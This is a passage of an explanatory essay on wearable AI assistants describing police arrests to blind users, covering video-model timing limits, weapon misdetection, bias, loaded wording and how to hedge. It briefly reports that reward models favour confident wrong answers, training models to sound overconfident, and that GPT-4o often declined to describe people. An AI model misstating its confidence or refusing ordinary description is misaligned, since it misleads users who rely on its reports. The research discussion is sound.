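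Extra frames help less than this arithmetic suggests. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about very short events in videos of sport, animals, machinery, games and other subjects. In a timed sample, 88 percent of the events lasted a second or less. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6 percent of the questions correctly, while people got 84.3 percent right on a sample of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 26.9 percent at one frame a second to 38.3 percent at five, but did slightly worse at eight and 16.

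The scoring was strict, because a model had to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question however the researchers ordered the options. Missing frames explain only some of the errors. Reviewers judged that eight frames a second showed enough to answer at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models in that check got fewer than a third of those questions right.

Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, found similar problems in much simpler, computer-generated videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash, taking one frame a second, reliably counted up to 12 changes that stayed on the screen if they came no faster than one a second. It counted brief blinks correctly in only 6.4 percent of videos. If this carries over to street scenes, an assistant will be much better at noticing that a man is on the ground than at noticing the brief action that put him there.

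A model can also give the right answer without following the sequence. When Baskar and colleagues raised the rate to four frames a second, the share of clips in which Gemini correctly counted a ball's hits against a wall rose from 19.6 to 29.3 percent, but the F1 score for its timing of those hits fell from 36.6 to 3.7. An assistant with this weakness might correctly report three blows but get their timing wrong, which would be a serious error if an officer drew a weapon between them.

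Liu and colleagues also shuffled the frames to see how much models depended on their order. Accuracy fell from 27.3 to 19.4 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and by less for two other models. Shuffling did not lower accuracy on questions about whether something had happened. So a model can do reasonably well on such a test while making little use of order, but who moved first depends entirely on order.

Newer models have made uneven progress. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-397B scored 22.8 percent, compared with 17.0 for the older Qwen3-VL-235B, but Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse than Qwen3.5-27B. Training aimed at short events may help more. *VideoPerceiver* (2025) reports a gain of 17.8 percentage points over a comparable small model on questions about road accidents whose critical moments lasted three seconds or less. None of these tests included Meta's Muse Spark or Google's Gemini 4 Live, which could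 do better.

### Describing a scene before it is over

Mustafa and Husain gave their systems up to two minutes of video at once, so a model could use what happened at 90 seconds to interpret what it had seen at 20. A live assistant can't do this. In two of their recordings, officers at the scene of a stabbing restrained someone who turned out to be the victim. A system with the whole recording can describe him as an injured man from the start. A live assistant would have to describe the handcuffs before the footage showed that he was the victim, and it could easily make the terrible mistake of saying that officers had caught the attacker.

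*SimplePro* (2026) separates offline tests, where the model has the entire video before it answers, from two kinds of streaming test. In reactive tests the model answers a question using only the video so far, and in proactive tests it must also decide when to speak. When a wearer asks what is going on, the task is reactive. A continuous session is closer to a proactive task, because the assistant must choose which changes to mention and when.

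*BLIP-Live* (2026) does not allow the model to revise an earlier response, a rule that suits spoken narration. An assistant can add a correction, but by then the wearer has heard the first version and may have acted on it.

Many streaming tests are easier than a real session. According to *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026), the main ones mostly ask a single question about what has already appeared and require an immediate answer. *Response-G1* (2026) notes that StreamingBench, an established test, samples its longest videos only once every five seconds. At that rate, a push lasting 0.3 seconds would have a 6 percent chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

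Timing rules can also be lenient. *OmniPro* (2026) accepts a response up to three seconds early or late. In the invented street scene, a dark object appears at 17 seconds and two bangs follow at 19. An assistant that first mentioned the object at 20 seconds would be on time under this rule, but too late to warn anyone. *SVUBench* (2026) gives the model two frames and one chance to speak every second, which is closer to a real session.

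Streaming models seem to be improving. *VideoChat3* (2026) reports that its model's skill with complete videos carries over to live streams. In *LiveStarPro* (2026), a model built for streaming beat an earlier one by eight points on a general video test but still trailed the strongest offline models on long videos. A model would most likely lose some accuracy if it had to narrate an arrest as it happened, because it would have less evidence for each sentence. It is unclear how much it would lose, since neither police benchmark has a live version.

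### Mistaken weapons

On October 20, 2025, an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of Doritos. According to The Hub News' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*, the school's security department cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported it to the school's resource officer. The officer called the police, who handcuffed Allen. Less than two months later, another detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and triggered a lockdown at a Florida school, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

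Both systems were specialised detectors, unlike the general models in smart glasses, and two incidents can't show how often such detectors are wrong. But developers know which objects detectors tend to mistake for weapons. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector whose developers trained it with 2,071 phones, banknotes, wallets and cards as examples of things that are not weapons. People often hold these objects around police, for example when they film an arrest on a phone or when a driver hands an officer a card.

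Poor views make even a known weapon harder to recognise. Mustafa and Husain also built a system that matches photographs of knives to a catalogue. Its score for ranking the right knife near the top fell from 85.7 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs to 63.4 on hard ones, with problems such as unusual angles, bad light or something blocking the view. People already knew that the objects in these photographs were knives, and a half-second glimpse of something in a moving hand contains much less information.

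Models can also describe what is usual instead of what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs. The models were right every time about the original versions, but counted correctly only 17 percent of the time on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers on the altered pictures matched the normal version. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the researchers removed the background, so the background was part of the problem. At an arrest, drawn guns and flashing lights could similarly lead a model to call a phone a gun, although this study did not test that.

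Expectations can also make a model miss real danger. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports that models lean towards normal explanations of surveillance video and often fail to detect crimes. Adding a step that steered the models towards criminal explanations raised their F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by 11.8 points on low-resolution footage. But on an ordinary street, where crimes are much rarer than in a test set, the same step could produce many more false alarms than correct warnings.

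It is hard to tell whether the newest general models confuse phones and guns less often, because the school incidents involved other kinds of software and the picture-counting study used models from early 2025.

### Does it matter who is in the picture?

People make biased mistakes about weapons too. Columbia University's *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don’t Exist* describes a study led by the psychologist Jon Freeman. Participants responding very quickly sometimes mistook a tool for a weapon when a Black man's face followed it.

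There is some evidence that AI models make related errors. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) gives examples of models guessing people's jobs from their race or clothes. In one, a model described a picture of an African man as a "mugshot" and used this to justify calling him a criminal. *VIGNETTE* (2025) found that three older models were generally better at identifying people and their activities when the people belonged to socially dominant groups. The pattern was inconsistent, though, since the models did well with French and Russian people but badly with Germans and Greeks.

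*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,343 questions about news photographs. Gemini 2.0 answered 91.6 percent of questions about occupation correctly, but 82.0 percent of those about race. These scores compare topics and do not show whether the models made more mistakes about Black people than about white people.

They also found that a model can describe an image faithfully and still stereotype the people in it. An AI judge gave the model Phi-4 the highest score for faithfulness to the image and the second-worst score for bias. So checking live narration for unsupported claims would not catch every slanted description.

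GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still infer people's character from their faces, usually with more bias than the older GPT-4o. Google's planned face redaction would still leave clothes and often skin colour visible.

The evidence on bias comes mainly from still pictures and doesn't show how often race or dress changes a model's description of an arrest. The police benchmarks don't show this either. Mustafa and Husain chose not to label people's race, gender or age, partly for privacy, and they acknowledge that finding no disparity is therefore not evidence that there is none.

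Clothes also matter at an arrest because they are often the main visual sign of who is an officer. One of the models in the study of intersectional biases identified a police officer partly from a red hat, which it treated as part of the uniform. If the officers are in plain clothes, a model has much less visual evidence of who they are, and "Two men are forcing another man into a car" could describe an arrest or a kidnapping.

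## Which words take a side?

A model that correctly recognises an arrest still has to put it into words, and those words can favour one side without including anything false. Between seconds 8 and 12 of the invented street scene, two officers take hold of a man who was filming, and all three fall. An assistant could narrate those four seconds in very different ways:

| Narration | Effect |
|---|---|
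| "Officers are restraining a suspect. He's resisting, and he's dragged them down." | Favours the officers |
| "Officers have attacked a man for filming them. They've thrown him to the ground." | Favours the man |
| "There's been an altercation. People are on the ground." | Hides who did what |
| "Two officers have taken hold of the man who was filming. They're all on the ground." | Observation with the actors named |

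The scene doesn't show why the officers approached, whether the man tried to get away or who caused the fall. The narration that favours the officers contains guesses about all three. The one that favours the man contains a guess about why the officers approached and a claim that they caused the fall. "There's been an altercation" is accurate, but a blind wearer would not learn from it that police were there.

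The plain version takes about six and a half seconds to say. If the voice starts 0.4 seconds after the officers take hold of the man, it finishes just before someone shouts "gun". The wording isn't perfectly neutral, because "the man who was filming" identifies him but may also sound like the reason for the arrest. If only one man is near the officers, "a man" is safer. "On the ground" is also a deliberate choice, since "fallen" sounds like an accident and "taken to the ground" sounds like a police technique.

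### Leaving out who acted

"Shots were fired" doesn't tell the listener who fired them. English has several ways to de-emphasize or leave out the person who acted, and *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) looks for four of them in American television news: passives ("a man was killed by an officer"), passives with no actor ("a man was killed"), nouns that replace the verb ("an officer-involved shooting") and verbs that need no actor ("a man died").

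The study used 192,944 stories from 2013 to 2019, covering 5,759 police killings and 7,943 killings by civilians, all with guns. For killings by civilians, it included only stories that named a suspect, so the reporters could have said who did it. At least one of the four constructions appeared in 35.6 percent of the stories about police killings and 28.8 percent of those about killings by civilians. The difference was larger in opening sentences.

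These figures include passive sentences that name the officer, which hide very little. Sentences about police killings were only about 14 percent more likely to leave out who did the killing, so the problem is real but smaller than the figures suggest.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 2,402 American adults, who each read a short story about a real police killing with the identifying details removed. The wording varied at random. Afterwards participants retold the story, and research assistants classified about half of the retellings. The table gives approximate results:

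| Wording of the opening sentence | Retelling says an officer shot or killed the man | Retelling uses the active voice | Retelling leaves out who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% | 29% |

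Readers of the two versions that used the phrase "officer-involved shooting" and left out the actor were nine percentage points less likely than readers of the active version to hold the officer morally responsible. It is unclear how much of this effect came from the phrase and how much from the missing actor. The passive version that named the officer made no significant difference, so an assistant can use the passive voice without much harm as long as it keeps the actor in the sentence.

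Including a true detail can influence readers as much as leaving one out. The half of participants who read that the man "was reportedly armed" were also nine points less likely to hold the officer responsible. That is often a sensible response to relevant information, but "armed" was also true of Alex Pretti, whose gun was in a holster.

Sometimes nobody near the scene knows who acted, as with the two bangs at 19 seconds. "Shots fired" would describe the bangs as gunfire and hide that the assistant doesn't know who was responsible. "Two bangs, I can't see from where" is just as quick to understand and makes clear that the assistant doesn't know the source.

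### Do verbs change what people remember?

An assistant could describe an officer's hand closing on a man's arm as "taking hold", "grabbing", "restraining" or "attacking". "Restraining" suggests that the man needed to be held back. "Grabbing" suggests speed or roughness, which a camera can sometimes confirm. "Attacking" is a characterisation, and it implies that the officer had no good reason.

The best-known evidence that a verb can change a witness's memory comes from two experiments that Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974. In the first, 45 students watched films of car crashes and estimated how fast the cars were going when they "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimates ranged from 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" to 31.8 for "contacted", according to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*. In the second, 150 students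 watched a film of one crash, which showed no broken glass. A week later, 16 of the 50 who had read "smashed" said they had seen broken glass, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who hadn't been asked about speed.

Psychology courses still teach this result, but it has not replicated well. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) showed 1,204 people a video of a crash and found that the verb had no overall effect on their speed estimates, even between "smashed" and "contacted". They list three earlier studies, from 1978, 1988 and 2021, that also found no effect. The reports of broken glass may also have a simpler explanation. According to Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Loftus now recalls that participants may have heard glass breaking. Zwaan is preparing a large replication in about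 20 languages.

Later information can still distort memory. *The misinformation effect* (2026), which repeated a different Loftus experiment, found a robust effect, though part of it came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

A less famous part of the Holmes study is more relevant to a blind wearer. The researchers asked 400 of their participants to suppose that a friend had used each of the five verbs to describe a different crash that they had not seen. "Smashed" implied an average speed of 61 miles per hour, "hit" 45 and "bumped" 19. Each person rated all the verbs side by side, which probably exaggerated the differences, but they are still much larger than the nine miles per hour between the highest and lowest estimates in 1974.

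So a verb may have little influence on people who saw the event for themselves and a lot on people who only hear about it. Consistent with this, participants in Holmes's study who wrote longer descriptions of the crash were less susceptible to the verb, perhaps because they remembered the crash better. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it appeared in both of the study's main experiments. If an assistant says an officer "attacked" a man, a sighted wearer who watched the officer take the man's arm can discount the word, but a blind wearer standing beside them may have no other account of what happened.

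Live commentary may influence even people who can see the event themselves. In *Das ist der Wahnsinn von Salvador*, Vögele and Gölz had 73 people watch a 2014 World Cup match with or without commentary, and the commentary seemed to affect how they judged the players, coaches and referees. The experiment only compared commentary with no commentary, so it can't show which words were responsible.

### What to call people and crowds

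Until the police accuse someone, "suspect" is a guess. In the invented scene, nobody has explained why the officers approached the man, so he is not a suspect as far as the assistant knows. "Protester" might be accurate at a demonstration, but the person might also be a journalist, a passer-by or a medic. "Victim" implies that someone has wronged the person. "Man in a green jacket" is longer but more helpful, because it lets a listener follow the same person from one sentence to the next.

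Even researchers who study slanted language have to choose a word for the people police kill. Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, collected 82,100 news articles about police killings in the United States and used software to find which details each one mentioned. They call everyone the police killed a "victim", including the roughly half recorded in their data as having attacked an officer.

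They compared 1,090 articles from liberal outlets with 1,002 from conservative ones. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each detail:

| Detail | Liberal outlets | Conservative outlets |
|---|---|---|
| The person was armed | 43.9% | 58.8% |
| The person was attacking | 36.9% | 53.9% |
| The person was fleeing | 22.8% | 33.6% |
| The person was unarmed | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| The person's race | 42.8% | 21.4% |
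| What an official source said | 58.6% | 80.8% |

Conservative outlets covered more killings in which the person was armed and attacking, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because the differences grew when Ziems and Yang looked only at cases where the detail was true. Their software matched keywords and sometimes made mistakes, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the differences. Two articles about the same death could both be accurate and still leave readers with different ideas of who was to blame.

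Words for crowds are harder to study in this way. Moreno-Medina and colleagues mention "rioter" and "demonstrator" as a loaded choice but left such pairs out because they are difficult to compare across thousands of unrelated stories. Most of the evidence comes instead from research on the "protest paradigm", a habit of covering protests mainly through violence, odd behaviour and official sources, with little about why people are protesting.

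*Visual framing at scale* summarises research on how the news covers protests. News stories have tended to present a protest as a riot, a confrontation with police or a spectacle more often than as a debate, though recent studies suggest that this tendency is weakening. Pictures matter as well as words, since audiences who saw images of conflict at Black Lives Matter protests thought less well of the protesters than audiences who saw images of solidarity. An assistant makes a similar choice when it describes one thrown bottle and leaves out 300 people singing.

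Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber (1999) showed each of 212 people one of three television news reports about the same anarchist protest. Viewers of the reports that favoured the authorities more were more critical of the protesters and less critical of the police. The reports differed in many ways, so the experiment can't show the effect of a single word such as "riot".

"Riot" is also a legal term whose meaning varies by country. In England and Wales, a riot requires at least 12 people using or threatening unlawful violence for a common purpose. Under US federal law, one violent person in a group of three can be enough. A camera might count the people but could not establish their purpose. For a wearer deciding which way to walk, "people are throwing bottles ahead on your left" is much more useful than "riot" or "protest".

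### Motives, and what comes first

"Resisting" and "fleeing" attribute a motive as well as describing movement. "He's pulling his arm away" is closer to what a camera picks up than "he's resisting", although a few still images may not show who is pulling. "Running from the officers" gives a direction, while "fleeing" adds that he is trying to escape. Both motives matter to the legal tests for the use of force.

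AI models easily add this kind of interpretation when the question suggests it. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 models 200 computer-generated pictures of people doing ordinary things. They asked for a plain description of each person, then for descriptions that considered that the person might have one of nine kinds of disability. In their illustration, a person working at a tidy desk is described as "withdrawn and tense" once the question mentions mental health, although the picture is the same.

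The share of descriptions that gained unsupported interpretation ranged from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 94.3 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at about 40 percent. GPT-4o wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42 percent of cases, which makes its low figure less impressive. An AI judge compared the texts without seeing the pictures, so the study measured how far each description departed from the plain one, not whether either was correct.

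The same thing might happen if a wearer asks "Why is he resisting?" A model that accepts the word could invent a reason for something it never saw. It would be better to describe what it can see, such as "two officers are holding his arms, and he's twisting". This is a guess based on the disability results, and that study didn't test arrests.

The order of details can also favour a side. Ziems and Yang found that when conservative outlets mentioned that someone was armed or attacking, they tended to do so slightly earlier in the article than liberal outlets did. Liberal outlets brought up wider injustice in policing much earlier than conservative outlets did. A wearer may hear only the first few words of a description before a siren drowns out the rest, whereas a reader can finish the article.

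Small connecting words also need care. One broadcast in the Moreno-Medina data reported that a man "was shot after he refused to drop a knife". "After" gives the order of events, but most listeners will also hear a cause. In the invented scene, "they took hold of him after he filmed them" would be true but would sound like an accusation. Two short sentences that give the events in order imply less, though listeners may still connect them.

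### What newsrooms and audio describers advise

Journalists have already dealt with many of these words. The Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, tells writers to avoid the vague term "officer-involved". If the police use it, reporters should ask how the officer was involved and who did the shooting. If the police don't say, reporters should state in the story that the information is missing.

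In 2020 the Associated Press advised care with "riot", which suggests uncontrolled chaos. It noted that focusing on rioting and property damage rather than the underlying grievance had in the past stigmatised large groups of people protesting against lynching and police brutality. In its guidance on reporting terrorism, the BBC similarly prefers specific terms such as "bomber" or "gunman" to "terrorist", so that audiences can judge for themselves "who is doing what to whom".

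Newsrooms also attribute disputed claims to the people who make them. A live assistant can follow some of these practices, but it can't call a police spokesperson, and it has no editor. The rule that transfers best is probably to acknowledge missing information. For example, an assistant can briefly say that it doesn't know who fired.

Audio description is closer to the assistant's job. A describer tells blind audiences what is visible in a play, film or television programme, usually between lines of dialogue. An influential American approach has the slogan "what you see is what you say". A describer who follows it would say that a woman clenches her fists and leave the audience to work out that she is angry. This treats blind people as able to draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do.

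Other describers and scholars think this is impossible to do consistently and sometimes unhelpful. The blind writer Georgina Kleege, in *More than Meets the Eye* (2018), questions whether a describer can be objective at all and argues for more openly personal description. The European guidelines from the ADLAB project (2014) allow interpretation and give describers strategies ranging from describing an expression to naming the emotion. Naming the emotion also takes less time, so "angry" can fit into pauses too short for "her jaw tightens and her eyes narrow."

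Some evidence supports the freer style. Agnieszka Walczak and Louise Fryer (2017) compared standard description with a more vivid, less neutral version among 36 people with visual impairments. The vivid version gave them a stronger sense of being present in the story.

This is a good reason to interpret films, but a weak one for interpreting arrests. A film's writer and director have usually decided whether a character is angry, and the describer can watch to the end first. No writer has decided what a man on the pavement intends, and a feeling of presence could make a wrong guess more convincing. The stricter tradition therefore seems the better starting point for describing motives. It helps less with describing who acted, because "a man falls to the ground" can be exactly what a describer saw and still leave out the officer who pushed him. The newsroom habit of asking who did it helps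 with that.

### When a list of movements fails the listener

Even a strict describer has to interpret a little. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys whose right eyelids close quickly. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A description of the eyelids alone would be the same for both boys, so it would miss that one of them is communicating. An assistant that described only movements would sometimes leave out the most important thing a sighted person could plainly see.

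For a chokehold, "An officer's arm is tight around his neck" is brief and makes the danger clear. "An officer is holding him from behind" might be accurate but would hide the danger, and "An officer's left elbow is bent in front of the man's chin" adds detail but is hardly clearer. Choosing the first description requires knowing that pressure on the neck can kill, so the choice involves judgement about what matters even though the description itself is an observation.

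"He's in a chokehold" is quicker to say than "The officer's arm is around his neck," but people may dispute the term. In 2014, a bystander filmed the New York police officer Daniel Pantaleo putting his arm around Eric Garner's neck. Garner died. Pantaleo's defenders said he had been attempting an approved "seatbelt" hold. The city's medical examiner cited a chokehold in the cause of death, and in 2019 a police department judge found that Pantaleo had used a banned chokehold. The department then dismissed him. An assistant that mentioned the arm and the neck would have told the listener about the danger without having to decide whether the hold was a chokehold.

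Surrender gestures are easier to describe because ordinary English already has a phrase for them. "He has raised both arms" could describe someone about to strike. If the assistant says "He's surrendering," it is guessing at his intention, since he might be about to run. "He has his hands up, and they're empty" describes their position and also conveys what the gesture normally means. This is still an interpretation, since people also put their hands up to reach a shelf, but an officer and a protester would probably both accept it while disagreeing about what should happen next. Where the position of the hands is in dispute, as it was in Ferguson, an assistant that saw them only briefly should describe only that moment.

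Breathing is the hardest case for an observation-only rule. If the microphone picks up a man saying that he can't breathe, the assistant should report his words. But people in serious trouble often can't speak. "He has stopped moving" is an observation, yet someone who can't see him could easily take it to mean that he has calmed down or given in. "He's gasping" could also be falsely reassuring, because some people gasp briefly after their heart stops. Under first-aid guidelines, rescuers should treat an unresponsive person who isn't breathing normally as being in cardiac arrest.

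A trained sighted bystander who saw a man go limp would infer that he might not be breathing and shout for help. A wearable assistant can tell its wearer, "He's gone limp, and he may not be breathing." The warning about his breathing goes beyond what the camera recorded, and it needs the "may" because the assistant could be wrong. The assistant can give this warning without assigning blame, and a blind wearer who hears it has the chance to call an ambulance.

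## How should an assistant express doubt when it has seconds to speak?

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. An assistant is badly calibrated if it says "he has a gun" in the same tone whether it is right nine times in ten or three times in ten. A hedge such as "appears to" or "I can't tell" takes time to say, and it can improve the match only if it comes at the right moment and the listener understands it.

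### Four kinds of doubt

An assistant near an arrest can be unsure for at least four reasons:

| Source of doubt | Example | Words that fit | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor view | An officer's back hides the man's hands | "I can't see his hands from here" | Turning the camera, or waiting |
| Ambiguous object | Something dark shows for half a second | "Something dark in his hand, I can't tell what" | A longer or closer look |
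| Unseen earlier events | The camera was off until the bangs | "I didn't see how this started" | Someone who was watching, or another recording |
| Unknown intention | The man's arm moves while officers hold it | "His arm is moving, I can't tell why" | Often nothing a camera can record |

The wearer can respond differently to different causes of doubt. If the view is blocked, turning their head may help, though nobody should have to walk towards an arrest to get a better picture. If the assistant doesn't know what happened before the camera was on, asking a bystander might help.

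Blind wearers have a particular reason to want the assistant to say why it is unsure. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed themselves for an AI's minor errors, assuming they had aimed the camera badly or the light was poor. They often couldn't tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. If the assistant says "I can see it, but I can't tell what it is," the wearer knows the camera is pointing the right way.

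"AI can make mistakes" fits none of the four. It applies equally to every sentence, so the wearer can't tell which one to doubt. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people rated such phrases lower than specific encouragement, such as to "double-check for accuracy". The ratings measure what people think of the wording, not what they do after hearing it.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested disclaimers on written advice with 52 people and found that the disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much influence people said it had. This is weak evidence because the question can't have measured influence very well. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly the same as people who saw one.

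### What listeners hear in "likely", "possible" and "appears to"

"Likely" usually suggests a chance of around 70 percent, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. But interpretations vary widely. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, some users took "likely" to mean less than 10 percent and others 100 percent. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50 percent or less, perhaps because even a one-in-ten chance of setting off an avalanche is high.

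"Possible" is worse, because people use and understand it to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, according to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 AI models to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the answers with pooled results from 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but put "possible" at about 51 percent on average, against about 37 for people. A model that estimates a 50 percent chance might therefore say "possible", which many listeners would take to mean a good deal less.

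The same review also reports that people read a probability word as a higher chance when the consequences are severe, and as a lower one when the event is rare. A gun in a stranger's hand is dangerous and, in most places, rare, so it is hard to predict what chance a frightened wearer will take "possibly a gun" to mean.

"Appears to" was not among the 11 expressions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) groups "appears" with "might" and "perhaps" as signs of low certainty, below "likely". But "I can't tell" is harder to misunderstand than "appears to", which listeners may treat as a formality because reporters also write that a video "appears to show" something they can see quite well.

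Numbers would express doubt more exactly than words alone. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested written formats that put a range beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Saying the range aloud would add more than a second, and it would help only if the model had a trustworthy number to give.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that people also signal doubt through intonation, pitch and hesitation. If a synthetic voice says "maybe a gun" as briskly as "bus stop ahead", its tone may undercut the hedge.

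### Do models sound unsure at the right moments?

By default, assistants do not express doubt reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how confident they were. It used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence.

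*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 questions about short videos. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 whether it was given up to 18 frames per video or only six.

Ortiz concludes that the model can't detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer, but his other figures suggest that its stated confidence carried some information. When the system kept only the model's more confident answers, errors fell from 23.6 to 9.4 percent, though it answered only about 64 percent of the questions. With six frames, the same cut-off still held errors to about 9 percent, because it rejected more answers. However, a stated confidence of 90 percent was less reliable when the model had fewer frames.

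Models also rarely decline to answer a question. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) added the option "I cannot determine this from the video" to 129 questions. Three open models chose it between 0 and 11.6 percent of the time, and the model that chose it most often still got half of its remaining answers wrong.

Assistants may sound too sure partly because of how they are trained. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. They also recognised correct answers less often when those answers expressed doubt, so a model trained on such scores would learn to sound sure.

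Better training can help somewhat. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and for its reasoning. This is close to the distinction between observation and inference, and could help an assistant say "he's reaching into his jacket, I don't know why". The method combines the scores using a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score. If the model is 90 percent confident in its reasoning but only 30 percent confident in what it saw, the combined confidence is 45 percent.

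But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained this way could look well calibrated overall even though its confidence had little to do with the particular case. The stated confidence often barely changed when the researchers swapped in different visual descriptions or reasoning, and calibration training made this more common.

The evidence on audio is slightly more encouraging. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) tested four open models that answer questions about recordings. They measured how often a model was less sure of a randomly chosen wrong answer than of a randomly chosen right one. Removing the audio cut this by about ten percentage points, whereas removing the question cut it by one. The models' doubt therefore depended on the audio, though they sometimes gave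 confident answers that the audio did not support.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, in which AI models placed puzzle pieces by following instructions from a person who couldn't see the board. When several pieces looked alike, the models' error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent, but their uncertainty hardly changed. A wearable assistant could have the same problem when it glimpses a phone or a gun in a moving hand.

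They then showed recorded turns to 210 people, who took the role of the person giving instructions. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78 percent of its wrong placements. When the message described the piece precisely and hedged if the placement was wrong, they accepted 36 percent of the wrong placements and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

But the researchers knew the answers and put the hedges where they belonged. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, the hedges could do more harm than good, so just telling a model to hedge more is unlikely to work. An assistant could instead tie some hedges to facts about its evidence. If an object appears in only one frame, or somebody blocks part of the view, the software can make the assistant say "I can't tell", regardless of the model's stated confidence. Ortiz proposes a similar method, which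 would cap confidence at what the evidence can support, but has not yet built it.

### How blind people catch errors, and miss them

For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind people tweets with automatic captions and warned them that some captions were wrong. One caption, marked as uncertain, described a photo of Hillary Clinton walking on stage as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. The tweet was about whether "our best days are behind us", so one participant imagined an older skateboarder. She said she would probably have shared the tweet.

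In a second study with 100 people, participants trusted ill-fitting captions less when the wording stressed the chance of being wrong than when it stressed the chance of being right. The difference was small, 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale. The wording did not affect trust in captions that did fit, and almost any description would fit an arrest. The captioning software was far worse than today's, but people may well still explain away strange descriptions.

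Better models have made errors rarer and harder to notice. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app running GPT-4o for two weeks. Its first descriptions of photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But 22.2 percent of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, often in small ways, such as 200mg instead of 100mg. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. A wearer who hears "something dark in his hand" will naturally ask a follow-up question, "Is it a gun?"

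*Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes how 26 blind participants check what an AI tells them. They take another photo, compare apps, use their other senses or ask someone sighted. But in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), people testing a prototype that recognised food packets noticed only half of its mistakes, even after several attempts. Most ways of checking are also too slow to use during a street arrest. One participant in *Say It My Way* (2026) said she wouldn't feel comfortable using such a tool on the street.

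Comparing several AI descriptions works surprisingly well when there is time. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind and low-vision people either one description of a picture or nine from three models, as a list or with software summarising where they agreed and disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable:

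| What participants received | Unreliable claims noticed per picture | Correct warnings, in total | False alarms, in total | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| A list of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| A summary of agreements and disagreements | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

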